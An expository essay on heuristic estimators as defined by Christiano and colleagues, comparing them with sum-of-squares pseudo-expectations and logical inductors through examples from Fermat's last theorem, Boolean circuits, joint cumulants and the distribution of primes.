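Fermat's last theorem is an example of how estimates change as arguments accumulate. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. For n = 4, assuming independence gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking the case where the larger of a and b is 6 lowers this to 2.3%, because the only candidate for c is 7, and 7⁴ − 6⁴ = 1,105 is not a fourth power. Any solution whose numbers share a factor comes from a smaller solution, so the chance falls to 1.4%. Correcting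 for how fourth powers are spread out and for their remainders on division by 5 raises it to 2.2%.

For n = 3, the first estimate gives probability 1 that a solution exists. But a formula turns each solution into a larger one, and every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. There are no small solutions, so there are none at all, and the estimated probability drops from 1 to 0.

### What an estimator should satisfy

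Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a quantity X and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess, which they also write with the symbol Ẽ. They want it to have six properties:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimates are linear, so the estimate of X + Y is the sum of the separate estimates.
- For every proof that X is never negative, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
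- Irrelevant arguments don't change an estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change an estimate.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of the separate estimates.

A pseudo-expectation also has the first two properties. The third, called respect for proofs, corresponds to the squares condition. A pseudo-expectation must respect every sum-of-squares proof within its degree, even if nobody has found it. An estimator only has to give a quantity a nonnegative estimate once someone supplies a proof that the quantity is nonnegative, but that proof can be much longer and of a different kind. In 2022, the researchers who proposed the definition knew of no estimator with all six properties. The fourth and sixth aren't precise yet, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when two quantities are connected.

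The beliefs about parity equations come close to meeting these conditions for one narrow class of quantities. If the sum-of-squares reasoner hasn't deduced the signs of the products A, B or AB, she estimates all three as 0, so her estimate for AB is the product of the other two. She also gives every square within her degree a nonnegative estimate. But she can't use arguments that others give her. An estimator that respects proofs would have to lower its estimate for at least one equation if it were shown the contradiction that Gaussian elimination finds. Her rules can't use that proof because its products are too long.

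The list deliberately omits the property that a valid argument always improves the estimate, since a valid argument can make it worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimator starts with 0 for their sum. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually mislead the estimator this way with only valid arguments.

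### Estimates below zero

Christiano and colleagues study the problem in a simple setting, Boolean circuits, which compute an output bit from input bits in small logical steps. They want to estimate how often the output is 1 for random inputs. Random sampling works, but it would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹². With an argument about the circuit's structure, one might be able to tell them apart quickly.

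In their example, three random bits feed into two AND gates, and the output is 1 when exactly one of the gates gives 1. One circuit that fits their numbers uses a bit u that is 1 when z₁ and z₃ differ. The first gate computes "u and (z₁ or z₂)" and the second computes "u and (z₂ or z₃)". Treating the inputs to each gate as independent gives each gate a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, which is correct. Treating the two gates as independent then gives the output a probability of

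3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64.

The true probability is only 1/4, because both gates use u and often give the same output. They both give 1 with probability 1/4, and an argument that included this fact would correct the estimate.

Such an argument supplies a pair probability, so the estimator soon faces the difficulty from the last section: it knows about pairs and must guess about triples. Christiano and colleagues consider this the largest obstacle to making the presumption of independence precise. Their best attempt uses joint cumulants. The joint cumulant of three quantities measures whatever part of their average product the separate averages and pair averages leave unexplained. Setting it to 0 gives

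Ẽ[xyz] = Ẽ[xy]Ẽ[z] + Ẽ[xz]Ẽ[y] + Ẽ[yz]Ẽ[x] − 2Ẽ[x]Ẽ[y]Ẽ[z].

If z is unrelated to x and y, this reduces to Ẽ[xy]Ẽ[z], as it should. But the formula can give impossible answers. In Kramár's example of three sentences with probability 1/3 each and 0.01 for each pair, it gives the probability that all three are true as 0.01 − 2/27, or about −0.064. A sum-of-squares reasoner of degree 6 would never give that answer. For the three coins, the formula gives "all heads" a probability of −1/16, the same negative weight we found earlier. The full method's estimates for circuits also often fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so its inventors reject it.

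Later work has studied the conditions separately. According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), a chapter of Neyman's 2024 thesis studies linearity and respect for proofs in Boolean circuits. The paper itself develops a new condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Under the law of iterated expectations in ordinary probability, today's expectation equals the average expectation one foresees holding tomorrow. If a reasoner now estimates 10 but expects the next argument to move her estimate to 12 on average, she should already estimate 12.

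Logical inductors satisfy a version of this law in the long run, since their current prices approach their expectations of their future prices. A pseudo-expectation satisfies it exactly, for as many updates as its degree allows. If x is 0 or 1, then Ẽ[fx] + Ẽ[f(1 − x)] = Ẽ[f], so the two updated estimates of f, weighted by their probabilities, average to the current one. The law is harder to state for heuristic estimators, because the new information is an argument, and there is no given probability distribution over the arguments someone might present.

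The three standards compare as follows:

| | Pseudo-expectation of degree d | Logical inductor | Heuristic estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Polynomials in the variables of one problem | Every sentence of a formal language | Any formally defined quantity |
| Must respect | All sum-of-squares proofs up to degree d | Patterns that polynomial-time traders can use | Each proof that someone supplies |
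| When this holds | At once | In the long run | Once the proof arrives |
| Where proofs don't settle the value | Any value in a range | A price learned from experience | The product of separate estimates, by default |
| Computing cost | Polynomial for fixed d | Computable, with no stated time limit | Efficient by definition, but no known example has all six properties |

Christiano and colleagues mainly hope to use heuristic estimators to reason about neural networks, where they expect formal proofs to be impossible. Neither of the other standards can replace heuristic estimators there, because a low-degree pseudo-expectation may leave too wide a range of possible values and a logical inductor may take too long.

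### Pseudo-distributions and the primes

In *A different type of pseudo*, Barak wonders whether pseudo-distributions could help formalise the heuristics that treat the primes as if they were chosen at random. He doesn't develop the idea, but the conditions above suggest what it could contribute. Let xₘ be 1 if m is prime and 0 otherwise. A pseudo-expectation could satisfy xₘxₘ₊₁ = 0 for every m above 2, which would rule out neighbouring primes, and the squares condition at degree 4 would prevent negative estimates for pairs such as xₘxₘ₊₂.

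For twin primes, though, these tests would give only a range of acceptable values, and another method would have to pick the estimate. For the planted clique, pseudo-calibration picks the values by matching averages in a random model. The obvious model for the primes is Harald Cramér's, which includes each number m independently with probability 1/ln m. But it predicts N/(ln N)² twin primes, without the correction of about 32%, and infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. Someone would have to add facts about divisibility to the model, and there is no accepted rule for choosing them.

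Christiano and colleagues warn that allowing every provable fact would let people derive any conclusion they liked. For example, suppose m is a known prime with 41 million digits, and Q is any claim about other numbers to which the model assigns a probability of 1%. The statement "m is prime, or Q" is true because m is prime. But the model assigns only about a 1 in 94 million chance to m being prime, so restricting the model to cases where the statement holds raises the probability of Q from 1% to about 99.9999%.
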